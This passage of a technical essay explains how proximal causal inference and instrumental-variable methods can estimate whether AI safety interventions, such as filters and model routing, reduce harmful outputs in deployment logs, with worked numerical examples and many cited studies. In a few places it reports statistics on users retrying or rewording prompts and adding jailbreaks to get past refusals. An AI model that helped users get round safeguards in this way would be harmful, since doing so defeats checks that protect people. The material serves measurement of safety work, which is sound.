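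The usual version also assumes that the bridge has the same slope with and without the intervention. This is false in the chat example, where the slopes are 9 and 18. The method still gives the correct answer of −1.4, but only by coincidence. Like an ordinary regression that included U, it gives most weight to levels of intent where uptake is closest to 50%, and the uptake rates here, 70% and 30%, are equally far from 50%. If uptake among risky conversations were 90%, the same regression would give −0.94. For a safety intervention that reduces harm in proportion to the risk, it is better to estimate a separate slope for each group, as in the table above.

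Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues applied the two regressions to right heart catheterisation, in which doctors pass a tube into the heart to monitor it. They compared 2,184 intensive-care patients who had the procedure within a day of admission with 3,551 who did not. The outcome was survival time up to 30 days. Ordinary regression with the recorded covariates estimated the effect as −1.25 days (standard error 0.28). The proximal estimate was −1.80 days (standard error 0.43), which suggests that the procedure does more harm than the ordinary estimate implies.

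The proxies in this study are hard to defend. The researchers considered four blood measurements equally suitable for either role and assigned them by how strongly they were associated with the treatment and the outcome. They used two, blood acidity and the volume of red cells, as W. But a doctor may order the procedure because of an abnormal blood result, in which case W influences who gets the procedure. Some of the blood tests may also have followed the procedure, since both took place within the first day. The difference between the two estimates is therefore weak evidence about hidden confounding in these patients.

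The same approach extends to treatments that change over time, as when a service routes each message separately. The analyst solves one bridge for the last decision, treats the result as the outcome for the decision before it, and works back to the first. In a study of methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis with 1,010 patients, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues used earlier counts of tender joints as W and a health questionnaire as V. The proximal estimate was −0.37 tender joints (95% interval −0.67 to −0.13), compared with −0.23 (−0.43 to −0.02) from the standard method. Each decision needs its own valid proxies, so the conditions become harder to meet as a conversation gets longer.

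### Why flexible versions are unstable

An analyst who doesn't want to assume a straight line could let h be any function of W. The recorded equation is then an integral equation, and it is usually ill-posed, so small errors in the recorded harm rates can produce large errors in h. This happens because averaging over W within each value of V smooths h. Very different functions can have almost the same averages, so which one fits best depends largely on sampling noise.

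Even the yes-or-no case is unstable when the proxies are weak. Suppose W equalled 1 in 20% of risky conversations and 10% of ordinary ones, and V equalled 1 in 30% of risky conversations and 20% of ordinary ones. Among the conversations without the intervention, the share with W = 1 would differ by only 0.53 percentage points between V = 1 and V = 0, with a standard error of 0.31 points. The analyst would have to divide by this difference to get the slope. The conventional confidence interval for the effect would run from about −2.8 to 0, and even that interval would be unreliable because the denominator is so close to zero.

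The standard remedy is regularisation, which penalises extreme bridges and makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias. Kallus and colleagues use two functions. One is a candidate bridge, and the other is used to find the combinations of V and D at which the candidate's errors average furthest from zero. The analyst picks the bridge whose worst average error is closest to zero. Either function can be a neural network or a kernel method, which builds a smooth curve from similarities between data points. *Minimax Kernel Machine Learning for a Class of Doubly Robust Functionals* (2021) applies kernels in this way to the doubly robust estimator. Cui and colleagues doubt that such flexible estimates will converge fast enough when there are many covariates, and prefer simple models for both bridges. Simple models are probably the better choice for rare harms and a handful of proxies, though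 the analyst should try several models.

The final estimate can be more stable than the bridges used to compute it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Inference for Proximal Causal Learning with Weak Proxies*, measure proxy strength by the smallest singular value of the matrix that links V to W, which is near zero when some variation in one proxy barely shows in the other. The older bound on the estimate's bias multiplies the error bounds for the two bridges, which counts the penalty for weak proxies twice. They prove that the penalty enters the bias only once. In their simulation, the older bound was about 50 times the true bias, while theirs was less than twice the true bias. Moderately weak proxies are therefore less of a problem than earlier theory suggested, provided they satisfy the role conditions.

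### Average effects and complier effects

The proximal method estimates the average effect, whereas an instrument gives the complier effect. An instrument can also serve as V, since it affects assignment and affects harm only through assignment. If the log contains W, using the random default from the earlier example as V would give −1.4 instead of −1.0. In practice, the default would be a poor choice of V. Among conversations without the intervention, it changes the share with W = 1 by only 0.45 points (standard error 0.30), because users' intent is nearly the same under both settings.

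A more useful consequence, shown by Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, is that an instrument related to the hidden confounder can still be a valid V. The staged release described earlier, in which 27% of conversations were risky in one region and 20% in the other, gave an instrumental variable estimate of about zero. If the regions were equally large, using region as V and the classifier flag as W would give a proximal estimate of −1.56 points, the true average effect across both regions. This works only if the regions differ in harm solely because they have different shares of risky conversations. If one region also had a different system prompt, region would affect harm through that prompt too and would not be a valid V.

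### Two methods from 2026

Researchers have recently tried to make proxy methods depend less on the analyst's choices. In *PROXIMALFM*, Muller, Kharel and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on simulated datasets in which the hidden confounder and the true effects are known. Given a new dataset with the proxies labelled by role, the network estimates the average effect for cases with particular covariates, and the uncertainty of that estimate, without solving a bridge equation. The method still requires all the proximal conditions, and the real data must also resemble the simulated data. The researchers generated more proxies than confounders in the simulations to make completeness more likely, but this does not guarantee it.

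On 288 datasets that combined real covariates with simulated proxies, treatments and outcomes, ProximalFM was competitive throughout. It compared best with other methods when confounding was strong and the proxies were weak. Ordinary methods that treated the proxies as covariates did surprisingly well except in that case. But ProximalFM hardly improved beyond 2,048 rows, the largest size used in its training, and its intervals were too narrow on these datasets. On a physical test system with a known causal structure, ordinary methods beat every proximal method, though this test had only twelve configurations.

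These limits matter for deployment logs. At a harm rate of 2%, a sample of 2,048 conversations contains about 41 harmful ones, too few to estimate a change of one or two percentage points with any precision. Muller and colleagues also trained the network on continuous outcomes, but logs usually record harm as yes or no. ProximalFM may be useful for severity scores in small studies, but the four-group calculation above is a better starting point for large logs.

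The method in *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung, 2026) does not require the analyst to label the proxies. It divides them into blocks and holds one back. From the remaining blocks and the covariates, it learns a summary that makes the treated and untreated groups comparable, so that the held-out block no longer helps to predict who received the treatment. The analyst then adjusts for the summary as usual. This is valid if the held-out block does not affect the treatment and reflects every hidden difference that matters for the outcome. If nobody knows which block qualifies, the PROBE algorithm tries many splits, discards those that fail the balance check, and takes the estimate on which the largest group of splits agrees.

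In one set of simulations, where each proxy was an image and the true effect was 1, PROBE's average error was 0.019, compared with 0.31 for adjustment for all the proxies. On three benchmarks with real covariates, PROBE was the most accurate method once and among the three most accurate twice, while methods given the wrong proxy roles became much less accurate. These results are good evidence that wrong roles reduce accuracy, but weaker evidence of how PROBE would perform on real logs, because Jung generated the benchmarks' proxies with a fixed recipe that included several valid blocks. In a real log, several invalid blocks could share a flaw that gives them similar wrong estimates, and the vote could then select a wrong answer.

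The balance condition is also demanding, because the proxies that are not held out must together capture nearly everything about intent that influences assignment. With only the two proxies of the chat service, PROBE could hold out W and build its summary from V. But even among conversations with V = 1, W equals 1 in 44% of those with the intervention and 24% of those without it, so no summary of V passes the check. Bridge functions can work with much noisier proxies if the analyst assigns their roles correctly.

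## Which logged variables could serve as proxies, and can the proxy conditions hold?

In an AI service, whether a logged variable can fill either proxy role depends largely on which systems read it. The treatment-side proxy V can be a variable that the router reads but the answering model does not, and the outcome-side proxy W can be one that the model reads but the router does not. A variable that both read fits neither role, and the analyst should adjust for it as an ordinary covariate.

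The analyst also has to decide what the proxies stand for. *Proxy Controls and Panel Data* (2018) points out that a persuasive argument for proxies generally starts from a particular set of unrecorded variables. For a rollout, these might be the user's intent or the developer's worry about a wave of abuse, and a good proxy for one may carry no information about the other.

| Candidate | Possible role | Arrow that would disqualify it |
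|---|---|---|
| Text from an earlier conversation | V or W | V → harm, if a memory feature shows the text to the model; W → intervention, if the router reads it |
| Earlier policy flags | V | V → harm, if flags also bring warnings or suspensions |
| Account history | V | V → harm, if the account type determines tools or limits |
| Harm in a product the intervention did not touch | W | Intervention → W, if blocked users move there |
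| Incident tickets | V | V → harm, if the ticket leads to other fixes |
| Alert volume | W, if it comes from another product | W → intervention, if the alerts prompt the change |
| Release notes | Weak as either | V → harm, if users read the note and react |

### Traces of the user's intent

A user's own messages probably reveal the most about intent, but those from earlier in the same conversation rarely qualify as proxies because the model reads them and the router usually does too. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the safety classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, files and web search results. By default, a blocked request goes to an Opus model instead. If this switch is the intervention, any text in the model's context can affect both assignment and harm.

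Messages from a different conversation are better candidates, unless the service carries information from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI limits them to rare, high-risk situations, but that is where earlier text is most informative about risky intent.

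Earlier policy flags usually belong on the treatment side because safety systems act on them. According to an OpenAI help page, an account that has recently made many risky requests about cybersecurity or biology can get extra checks on all its requests to certain GPT-5.6 models, even on unrelated subjects. The flags are a plausible V if these checks are the intervention under study, but not if the intervention is a different filter, because the flags then also affect harm through the checks. The user may also get the option to retry with a faster model that doesn't have these checks, which gives the flags another way to affect harm.

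One user's flags can affect other people. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that if an organisation doesn't give each end user a separate identifier, suspicious traffic can cause the whole organisation to lose access to a model. An analyst who used only each user's own flags would miss part of the reason for the assignment.

Account history, such as the account's age or payment plan, plays a similar role. A new account may be more likely to be subject to a strict filter. But a paid plan may come with a different model or more tools, which affect harm directly. The log normally records the plan, so the analyst can adjust for it and use something else as V.

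The most natural W is harm in a product that the intervention did not touch. It resembles the injuries in the flu vaccine example, since a user with harmful intent may misuse both products even though the filter works in only one. This proxy can fail if blocked users take their requests to the other product, or if the two products share enforcement. According to OpenAI's help page, the account-level checks can apply across ChatGPT and Codex, its coding assistant, so risky activity in one can change how the company treats requests in the other. Misuse of Codex would then be a poor W for a study of those checks in ChatGPT.

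### Traces of the developer's judgement

Developers' reasons are harder to trace because one record usually covers all of a day's conversations. The number of days therefore limits precision, as the number of weeks does for an instrument that varies only by week.

An incident ticket can be a valid V in principle. Engineers might tighten a filter because a ticket describes a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards), and V is allowed to influence assignment in this way. But the engineers will probably also respond by banning accounts or rewording the system prompt, and those changes affect harm by a route other than the filter. A ticket filed after the harmful output is not a valid V either, because the harm influenced the ticket.

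Alert volume is a poor choice for W, even though it rises with abuse, because a rise in alerts often prompts the intervention, which then lowers the number of alerts. Both forbidden arrows are therefore present, from W to the intervention and from the intervention to W. Alerts from another product could work if the deciding team doesn't see them and both products face the same wave of abuse.

Release notes help date a change and identify what shipped with it. But they record the decision rather than the worry that led to it, so they contain little further information about the hidden cause.

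### Two texts and two classifiers

In *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data*, Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith (2024) propose a way to build proxies from text when nobody has labelled the hidden confounder. Their motivating example compares two kinds of drug for stroke patients. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, may affect both the choice of drug and the outcome. It is missing from the structured records, but clinicians' notes may contain signs of it.

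The analyst keeps only text from before the treatment and selects two separate pieces for each patient, such as a nursing note and a report on a heart scan. Two language models, given no labelled examples ("zero-shot"), each use one piece to classify whether the patient is likely to have the condition. One model's outputs become V and the other's become W. If the pair passes a check, the analyst runs the two-stage regression described in the previous section.

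Chen and colleagues prove that these proxies meet the proximal conditions under four assumptions:

- The hidden confounder is a yes-or-no variable.
- The two texts are independent of each other once the confounder and the recorded covariates are fixed.
- The texts affect nothing except the proxies, so they are records that nobody acts on.
- Each proxy has some power to predict the confounder.

They also prove that some simpler designs fail. Adjusting directly for one model's answers leaves bias, as with any noisy proxy. If both proxies come from text written after the outcome, the treatment and the outcome can influence them. If both come from the same text, its peculiarities affect both, so they are not independent. Using one model on two separate texts, however, is valid in theory.

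The check uses the odds ratio between the proxies, which is the odds that W = 1 when V = 1 divided by the odds that W = 1 when V = 0, with the recorded covariates held fixed. If the hidden confounder is the only link between two informative proxies, the ratio should be above 1. A ratio near 1 suggests that at least one classifier's output carries no information about the confounder, and a very high ratio suggests that something else links the two texts. The analyst proceeds only if the ratio's 95% confidence interval lies entirely between 1 and a chosen upper limit, which Chen and colleagues set at 2.

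They first tested the method on simulated data with simple numbers in place of text and a true effect of 1.3:

| Texts | Classifiers | Odds ratio, 95% interval | Estimated effect, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | One | 1.35 to 1.42 | 1.304 (1.209 to 1.394) |
| Two | Two | 1.82 to 1.94 | 1.343 (1.273 to 1.425) |
| One | One | About 10¹⁶ | 1.430 (1.405 to 1.495) |
| One | Two | 7.9 to 8.41 | 1.407 (1.376 to 1.479) |

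The check rejected both designs that used a single text, and both gave intervals that missed the true effect.

The second test used real clinical notes and diagnoses from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients, with simulated treatments and outcomes. The effect was again 1.3. The classifiers were two open language models, FLAN-T5 XXL and OLMo-7B-Instruct. Chen and colleagues tried eight combinations of a diagnosis and two types of note, once with one model and once with both. Only two of the 16 attempts passed the check, and both used two models. One used heart-scan and radiology notes for coronary atherosclerosis, with an odds ratio between 1.37 and just under 2.00. The other used heart-scan and nursing notes for heart failure, with a ratio between 1.15 and 1.38. Both gave estimates with little bias and intervals that contained 1.3, while estimates from the attempts that failed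 were often biased.

The method needs the proxies' errors to be independent, but the proxies did not have to be accurate. For heart failure, the estimate was good even though OLMo classified 59% of patients correctly, fewer than the 65% that answering "no" every time would have got right.

Two successes are weak evidence for the check, and one of them barely passed. The simulated treatments and outcomes also did not depend on the notes, so the test could not show what happens when doctors act on a note. The second limitation is more worrying for a deployment log, where routers act on text all the time.

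An upper limit of 2 would also be wrong for the chat service. Its two proxies are valid by construction, but their odds ratio is 3.0 because both are fairly accurate, so the check would reject a pair that gives exactly the right answer. The check can also accept a bad pair. The weak proxies from the previous section are only slightly more common in risky conversations than in ordinary ones. If their errors have a correlation of only 0.05 at each level of intent, their odds ratio is 1.5 and the pair passes, but the estimated effect is −0.01 points when the true effect is −1.4. A sensible upper limit depends on how accurate the proxies are, which the analyst doesn't know.

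### Are two messages from one user independent given intent?

Two messages from one user usually have more in common than the user's intent. A nurse may ask about overdoses in two conversations, and a classifier may flag both even though the purpose is harmless. The nurse's profession then makes the errors in V and W correlated. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem in one failed attempt, where a patient's lung cancer had influenced both notes but was not a recorded covariate.

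Users also reuse their own text. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) studied 275,635 requests for stories in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models. About three-quarters of the requests (all but 68,271) had at least half of their three-word sequences in common with another request. When they linked a prompt to the earlier version it came from, that version was in a different conversation 94% of the time. Messages from two different conversations are therefore not necessarily separate pieces of evidence.

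Story writing probably exaggerates the problem, because people revise stories repeatedly and a few very active users produced much of this data. An analyst can reduce the problem by removing near-duplicates, choosing messages on different subjects and adjusting for language and topic. But I don't expect full independence when "intent" has only two values, because users with the same broad intent still differ in what they want and how they ask.

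### Do two language models make independent errors?

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Choosing more accurate classifiers could therefore make the proxies more dependent on each other.

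Panels of models that grade text show the same pattern. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about two independent ones. Question difficulty does not explain most of this correlation, since shuffling the errors among questions of similar difficulty left a correlation of only 0.06. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower average, 0.21, for ten open models that compared pairs of answers. Shared errors persisted across model families, prompt styles and training seeds.

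Correlations of this size would bias the estimate in the chat example heavily toward zero. If the errors in V and W had a correlation of 0.2 at each level of intent, the estimate would be −0.63 points instead of −1.4. With a correlation of 0.39, it would be −0.36.

These studies gave every model the same items, whereas Chen and colleagues gave each model a different text. Using different texts should remove errors caused by a misleading passage, but not those caused by a model's general habits. In the clinical notes for heart failure, V and W should have had an odds ratio of 1 among patients with the same diagnosis. The ratio was 2.07 when one model read both notes and 1.16 when a different model read each one. Chen and colleagues suggest that the single model relied on its training and gave similar answers whatever the note contained. Using two models is therefore worthwhile, but the simulated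 results suggest that using two texts matters more.

### When the router reads the proxy

Suppose the chat service's router uses the classifier flag, which the analyst has chosen as W. At each level of intent, a flag raises the chance of receiving the intervention by 25 percentage points, while overall uptake stays at 70% for risky conversations and 30% for ordinary ones. Among conversations with the same intent, treated ones are then more likely to be flagged, which violates the condition on W. The proxy estimate becomes −3.9 points, nearly three times the true effect.

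The analyst can fix this by swapping the roles. With the flag as V and the other variable as W, the estimate is again −1.4, because V is allowed to influence assignment. Chen and colleagues show that their design also works if clinicians act on one of the two texts, as long as the other is from before the treatment and nobody acts on it. *Regression-Based Proximal Causal Inference* (2024) gives a similar medical example, in which doctors base treatment on the CD4 count, a measure of immune cells, but the count is still only a proxy for the underlying confounder.

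Swapping works only if the other variable does not have the same problem. The condition can fail even if the router never reads W. If W is a language model's judgement of a message and the router scored the same message, an ambiguous phrase can skew both the judgement and the score, so that W and the assignment are related for a reason other than intent. The safest W comes from text or behaviour that no part of the routing system has processed, and the analyst needs the developer's documentation to establish this.

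### When the intervention changes the proxy

A flag computed from the whole conversation depends partly on what the user wrote after the intervention. If a filter refuses a request, the user may reword it more innocently or give up, which makes the flag less likely to fire. Suppose the intervention halves the rate of W in treated conversations, from 60% to 30% for risky ones and from 10% to 5% for ordinary ones, and nothing else in the example changes.

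The bridge without the intervention is still −0.8 + 18W. The bridge with it changes from −0.4 + 9W to −0.4 + 18W, because the same harm now goes with half as many flags. Across all conversations, the share with W = 1 falls from 20% to 14.6%. The estimated harm rates, in percentage points, are

without the intervention: −0.8 + 18 × 0.146 = 1.83

with the intervention: −0.4 + 18 × 0.146 = 2.23

The estimated effect is +0.40 points instead of −1.4, so an intervention that halves harm appears to increase it. This happens because the analyst applies each bridge to all conversations. The bridge with the intervention fits conversations with suppressed flags, so it overstates harm in untreated conversations, where flags fire at the full rate. The bridge without the intervention understates harm in treated conversations for the opposite reason. The error would be smaller if the intervention cut the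 rate of W by only 10%, which would give an estimate of −1.11. The sign would become wrong at a cut of about 42%.

Users change what they write after a refusal. Deshmukh and colleagues found that among sensitive story requests, 17% of the prompts after a refusal repeated an earlier prompt within two hours, compared with 8% after other responses. Among users who retried both in the same conversation and in a new one, retries avoided refusal 7% of the time in the same conversation and 28% in a new one. Even the first message of a new conversation can therefore be a reaction to the intervention.

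Services sometimes encourage such reactions. Anthropic tells users who want to return to Fable 5 after a switch that editing the previous message often helps. If the log keeps only the edited version, a message written after the intervention will appear to come from before it.

Jailbreak attempts may be less affected. In groups of related story prompts, 83% of first jailbreak prompts were also the first prompt in the group, which Deshmukh and colleagues take as a sign that users adopt this tactic from the start. But a user who added a long jailbreak to a refused request might have changed its wording enough to start a new group, so the true share of jailbreaks written in reaction to a refusal could be higher.

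### Several hidden causes at once

Proxies for intent don't correct for a developer's hidden reasons for deploying the intervention. Suppose a new jailbreak circulates in some weeks, which account for 20% of conversations. Without the intervention, harm in these weeks is 20% for risky conversations and 2% for ordinary ones, compared with 7.5% and 0.75% in other weeks. Engineers respond by raising uptake to 90% for risky conversations and 70% for ordinary ones, compared with 65% and 20% in other weeks. The overall uptake and harm rates at each level of intent are the same as before, and so is the true effect. But because V and W reflect only intent, the proxy estimate is −0.75 points, about half the true effect.

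Because the log records dates, an analyst could correct this failure by applying the proxy method within each week and averaging the results, which would give −1.4 again. This correction fails if all conversations in a week receive the intervention, or if the developer's judgement varies within a week, for instance because engineers target certain customers.

More hidden causes generally require richer proxies. A yes-or-no intent and a yes-or-no developer concern make four combinations, so V and W each need at least four values, and each must reflect both causes. *Proximal mediation analysis* (2021) notes that completeness generally fails if the hidden confounder has infinitely many possible values and the proxies have only a few categories. *The Proximal ID Algorithm* (2021) therefore recommends measuring a rich set of proxies. When completeness is doubtful, *Partial Identification of Causal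 Effects Using Proxy Variables* (2023) offers methods for finding a range of possible effects.

Adding proxies also increases the chance that one of them is invalid, and a single invalid proxy can severely bias the usual estimate. Rakshit, Shi and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2025) propose a remedy for linear models in *Adaptive Proximal Causal Inference with Some Invalid Proxies*. Given a valid W, each candidate for V implies a slope for the bridge. The valid candidates all give the same slope, so the median slope is correct if most candidates are valid. The method in *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (2025) requires only a correct lower bound on the number of valid candidates and works without identifying them.

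Both remedies suit studies in which candidate proxies fail for unrelated reasons. In a deployment log, one memory feature could carry every earlier message into the model's context and invalidate all the text proxies together. It would then be unsafe to assume that most of those proxies are valid, or even that at least one is.

### When pre-rollout data can help

The intervention cannot affect data from before the rollout, so using such data avoids the error that produced +0.40. Earlier outcomes are a common choice. *Regression-Based Proximal Causal Inference* suggests that they can be good proxies, and *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023) describes how studies that compare changes over time can treat them as negative controls. In the chat service, V and W could be records of a user's harmful outputs in two separate periods before the launch.

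Early data doesn't solve the other problems. The router may use the old records, which would rule them out as W, and the model's memory may include old conversations, which would rule them out as V. An earlier version of the filter may also have been running then.

Intent can also change between the earlier periods and the rollout. Suppose V comes from two months before the rollout and W from one month before. Each month, 8% of risky users become ordinary and 2% of ordinary users become risky, which keeps the risky share at 20%. V and W can both reflect the old intent of users who have since changed, so the proxies are no longer independent given current intent. The estimate is −1.03 points instead of −1.4. *Controlling for Unmeasured Confounding in Panel Data Using Minimal Bridge Functions* (2021) describes the same problem. Extra pre-treatment outcomes can help find the bridge function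 if the confounder is stable and the errors are independent over time. If the confounder changes, the paper's method has to use post-treatment outcomes for this step, and in a chat service the intervention may have affected those outcomes.

A developer can reduce the problem by taking W from the last few days before the rollout, when intent is nearly the same as at assignment, and V from an earlier period. The most credible pair is probably earlier policy flags as V and recent harm in a separate product as W. This pair is valid only if the flags influence harm solely through the intervention and the router has no access to the harm data from the other product. Using it restricts the study to people who used both products before the rollout. It also leaves out anyone who opens a new account to escape earlier flags, and these users may be among the most determined.

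## What if the log misrecords the intervention or the harm?

The calculations so far assume that the log correctly records the intervention, the instrument and the harm, but real logs often don't. For example, a log with one model name per conversation will mislabel some of the conversations that ChatGPT routed message by message. The effect on the estimate depends on which variable is affected and whether its values are missing or wrong. An analyst can see that a value is missing but can't tell that a value is wrong just by looking at it.

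### When only the use of an intervention is unrecorded

A developer who knows which conversations had the default on and which contained harm can estimate the default's effect on harm without knowing which conversations received the intervention. In the chat service this effect is still −0.36 points. It is the numerator of the Wald ratio, and the missing record affects only the denominator, which is the first stage. The developer also learns the sign of the complier effect and, because the first stage cannot exceed 1, that its size is at least 0.36 points.

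In 2023 the online petition site Change.org added an AI tool that drafts a petition from a short description. From 2 October to 15 December, users in the United States, Great Britain and Canada had the tool and users in Australia did not. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) confirmed the launch dates with the company but could not reliably tell who had used the tool, so they estimated the effect of access by comparing how petitions changed in the two groups of countries. Access lengthened the median petition by about 54 words, from 110. The estimated change in the share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days was −2.5 percentage points (95% interval −6.4 to 1.3), so there is no sign that access helped.

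Estimating the effect of using the tool, rather than having access to it, takes more assumptions. The researchers built a classifier for the tool's output and estimated that the tool wrote over half of the petitions by people who had access. If it wrote exactly half, and access mattered only through use, using the tool would change the share of petitions with a comment by −5.0 percentage points (interval −12.7 to 2.7, ignoring uncertainty about how many petitions the tool wrote). The assumption that access mattered only through use is doubtful, because readers who came to suspect AI text on the site may also have ignored petitions that people wrote unaided. Dividing the effect of access by the share of petitions the tool wrote would not work for petition length, because this Wald ratio applies to averages and the length estimates are for medians.

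Change.org had also run an A/B test of the tool for 26 weeks before the full launch. Such tests normally assign users at random, so access within the test would probably have been a better instrument than country. But Corpus and colleagues did not know which users had access, so they had to leave 82,504 petitions from this period out of their estimates. The missing access records limited their study more than the missing records of use.

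### When treated conversations are logged as untreated

Now suppose that the log has an entry for every conversation but some entries are wrong. Let s be the chance that the log shows a treated conversation as treated, and c the chance that it shows an untreated one as untreated. If these chances are the same whatever the default and the harm, then

recorded uptake = s × true uptake + (1 − c) × (1 − true uptake).

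Turning the default on changes recorded uptake by (s + c − 1) times the true first stage. The change in harm is calculated without the intervention record, so it stays the same. The Wald ratio therefore equals the complier effect divided by s + c − 1, which makes it too large.

If the log records a quarter of treated conversations as untreated, s is 0.75 and c is 1. Recorded uptake is 15% with the default off and 42% with it on, so the estimate is −0.36 / 0.27 = −1.33 points instead of −1.0. The table compares this with other errors in the same log.

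| Error in the log | Change in harm, points | Change in uptake, points | Estimate, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.36 | 36 | −1.0 |
| A quarter of treated conversations logged as untreated | −0.36 | 27 | −1.33 |
| The wrong default logged for 10% of conversations | −0.288 | 28.8 | −1.0 |
| The grader misses 10% of harmful outputs everywhere | −0.324 | 36 | −0.9 |
| The log stores the default in place of the actual status | −0.36 | 100 | −0.36 |

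*Measurement errors in the binary instrumental variable model* (Jiang and Ding, 2019) proves the general version of the first four rows. Errors in the treatment inflate the estimate, errors in the outcome shrink it, and errors in the instrument leave it unchanged because they shrink both differences by the same proportion. Errors in the instrument do increase the estimate's standard error, by about a quarter when 10% of defaults are wrong.

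The last row violates their assumption because whether the entry is wrong depends on the default. A service can easily make this error by logging the configured setting before the router or the user overrides it, and the estimate then shrinks to the effect of the default. An analyst therefore has to find out how the entry was produced before deciding which way it biases the result.

Recording treated conversations as untreated exaggerates the instrumental estimate but shrinks the proximal one. If the log misrecords a quarter of treated conversations this way, the proximal estimate in the chat service shrinks from −1.4 to −0.99 points, because the untreated group now includes treated conversations. A disagreement between the two methods may therefore come from logging errors rather than from a difference between compliers and other conversations.

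### Bounds when the error rates are unknown

An analyst who knows s and c can correct the Wald ratio by multiplying it by s + c − 1. Ura (2015), in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Mismeasured Endogenous Treatment*, shows that an analyst can still bound the complier effect when s and c are unknown. The bound nearer zero is again the effect of the default, which is −0.36 points in the chat service.

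The limit on the other side comes from the smallest possible share of compliers. The default can change the recorded status or the harm only in compliers' conversations, so there must be enough compliers to account for every change in the log. Harm and recorded status make four combinations. With a quarter of treated conversations mislabelled, turning the default on changes their shares as follows:

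- recorded as treated, harmful: +0.27 points
- recorded as treated, harmless: +26.73 points
- recorded as untreated, harmful: −0.63 points
- recorded as untreated, harmless: −26.37 points

Half the sum of the absolute changes is 27 points. This is the total variation distance, so at least 27% of conversations must be compliers. The complier effect therefore lies between −0.36 and −0.36 / 0.27 = −1.33 points. These bounds hold even if errors are more common in harmful conversations, as long as the default affects the record only through the true status.

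A second record of the intervention can narrow the range, even if its errors are related to those in the first. Suppose billing entries, like the log, miss a quarter of treated conversations, and the two records' misses are independent. Together they then capture 94% of treated conversations, and the far bound moves from −1.33 to −1.07.

If the errors may depend on the default, the record of the intervention is useless, and only the harm data can be used. Because harm is a yes-or-no outcome and its rate changes by 0.36 percentage points, the share of compliers could be as low as 0.36%, and the effect could be anywhere from −0.36 to −100 points. *Local Average and Marginal Treatment Effects with a Misclassified Treatment* (Ban, Kédagni and Acerenza, 2021) derives the same limit on the share of compliers for data with no record of the treatment.

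Ban and colleagues also obtain tighter bounds from a stricter model of the errors, in which errors flip the recorded status and whether a conversation's entry flips is unrelated to the default. The share of compliers then can't exceed the sum of recorded uptake under the two settings, 15% + 42% = 57%, so the range in the example narrows to between −1.33 and −0.63.

Lost records do not fit this model. The log can lose a complier's treatment record only when the default is on, because there is no treatment to record when it is off. If the log lost the treatment record for 60% of treated conversations, recorded uptake would be 8% with the default off and 22.4% with it on. The model would then cap the share of compliers at 30.4%, below the true 36%, and its range for the effect, −2.5 to −1.18, would exclude the true value of −1.0. Lost entries are probably more common in deployment logs than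 swapped ones, so Ura's wider bounds are the safer choice.

Bounds may be unnecessary with additional data. Yanagi (2018), in *Inference on Local Average Treatment Effects for Misclassified Treatment*, shows that an extra exogenous variable, which can be a yes-or-no covariate, can be used to identify the error rates and obtain a single estimate instead of a range.

### Guessing the version from the output

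If a log omits the model version, an analyst might train a classifier to infer it from the response. This is risky because the response also determines the measured harm, so the classifier's errors are related to the outcome.

Suppose a service gives a new version to a random half of 100,000 conversations, and the new version has no effect, so 2.8% of outputs are harmful in both halves. The classifier guesses the version correctly for 90% of harmless outputs. But harmful outputs resemble what people expect of the old version, so it labels 90% of them as old regardless of which version produced them. The analyst would find a harm rate of 4.9% for the old version and 0.6% for the new one, an apparent reduction of almost 90%.

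With an instrument, the same classifier biases the estimate much less. In the chat service, using the classifier's predictions in place of the recorded intervention would give −1.26 points instead of −1.0. If the intervention had no effect, the estimate would be zero, because the comparison of harm between the two defaults doesn't use the predictions. But the instrument only helps if there is a record of the default.

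Corpus and colleagues used their classifier only to estimate how common the tool's output was, not to decide which petitions counted as treated, because they were concerned that AI detectors can be biased. A petition's style may also affect how readers respond to it, so a detector based on style would have created the problem in this example. An analyst who must reconstruct the version should use traces that don't depend on the text, such as which server answered.

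### When incidents trigger fuller logging

Many services keep detailed records only for a sample of conversations and for those in which something went wrong. Suppose the chat service records the default setting for every harmful conversation but for only one in ten harmless ones. Among conversations with a recorded default, the harm rate is 18.1% with the default off and 15.5% with it on, and uptake is 21.6% with it off and 55.9% with it on. An analyst who drops the incomplete records estimates an effect of −7.5 points instead of −1.0.

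Kennedy (2020), in *Efficient Nonparametric Causal Inference with Missing Exposure Information*, develops estimators that can correct this. For a partly missing instrument, the basic idea has three steps:

1. Among conversations with a recorded default, estimate the chance that the default was on for each combination of covariates, intervention status and harm.
2. Apply these chances to all conversations, including those with no recorded default.
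3. Use the results to estimate uptake and harm under each setting, and divide the two differences as usual.

In the example, this gives exactly −1.0. The method requires values to be missing at random. Whether the default is missing may depend on the covariates, the intervention status and the harm, but once these are fixed it must not depend on the default itself. Every kind of conversation must also have some chance of a complete record, because weighting could not restore harmless conversations, for example, if the service kept no records of them.

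The full estimator adds a correction that uses the probability that a record is complete. With this correction, the estimator remains valid if either that probability or the chances from the first step are wrong, but not both, as long as the model of how the default depends on covariates is right. Developers know the probability of a complete record if they set the logging rates, and they know how the default depends on covariates if they randomised it.

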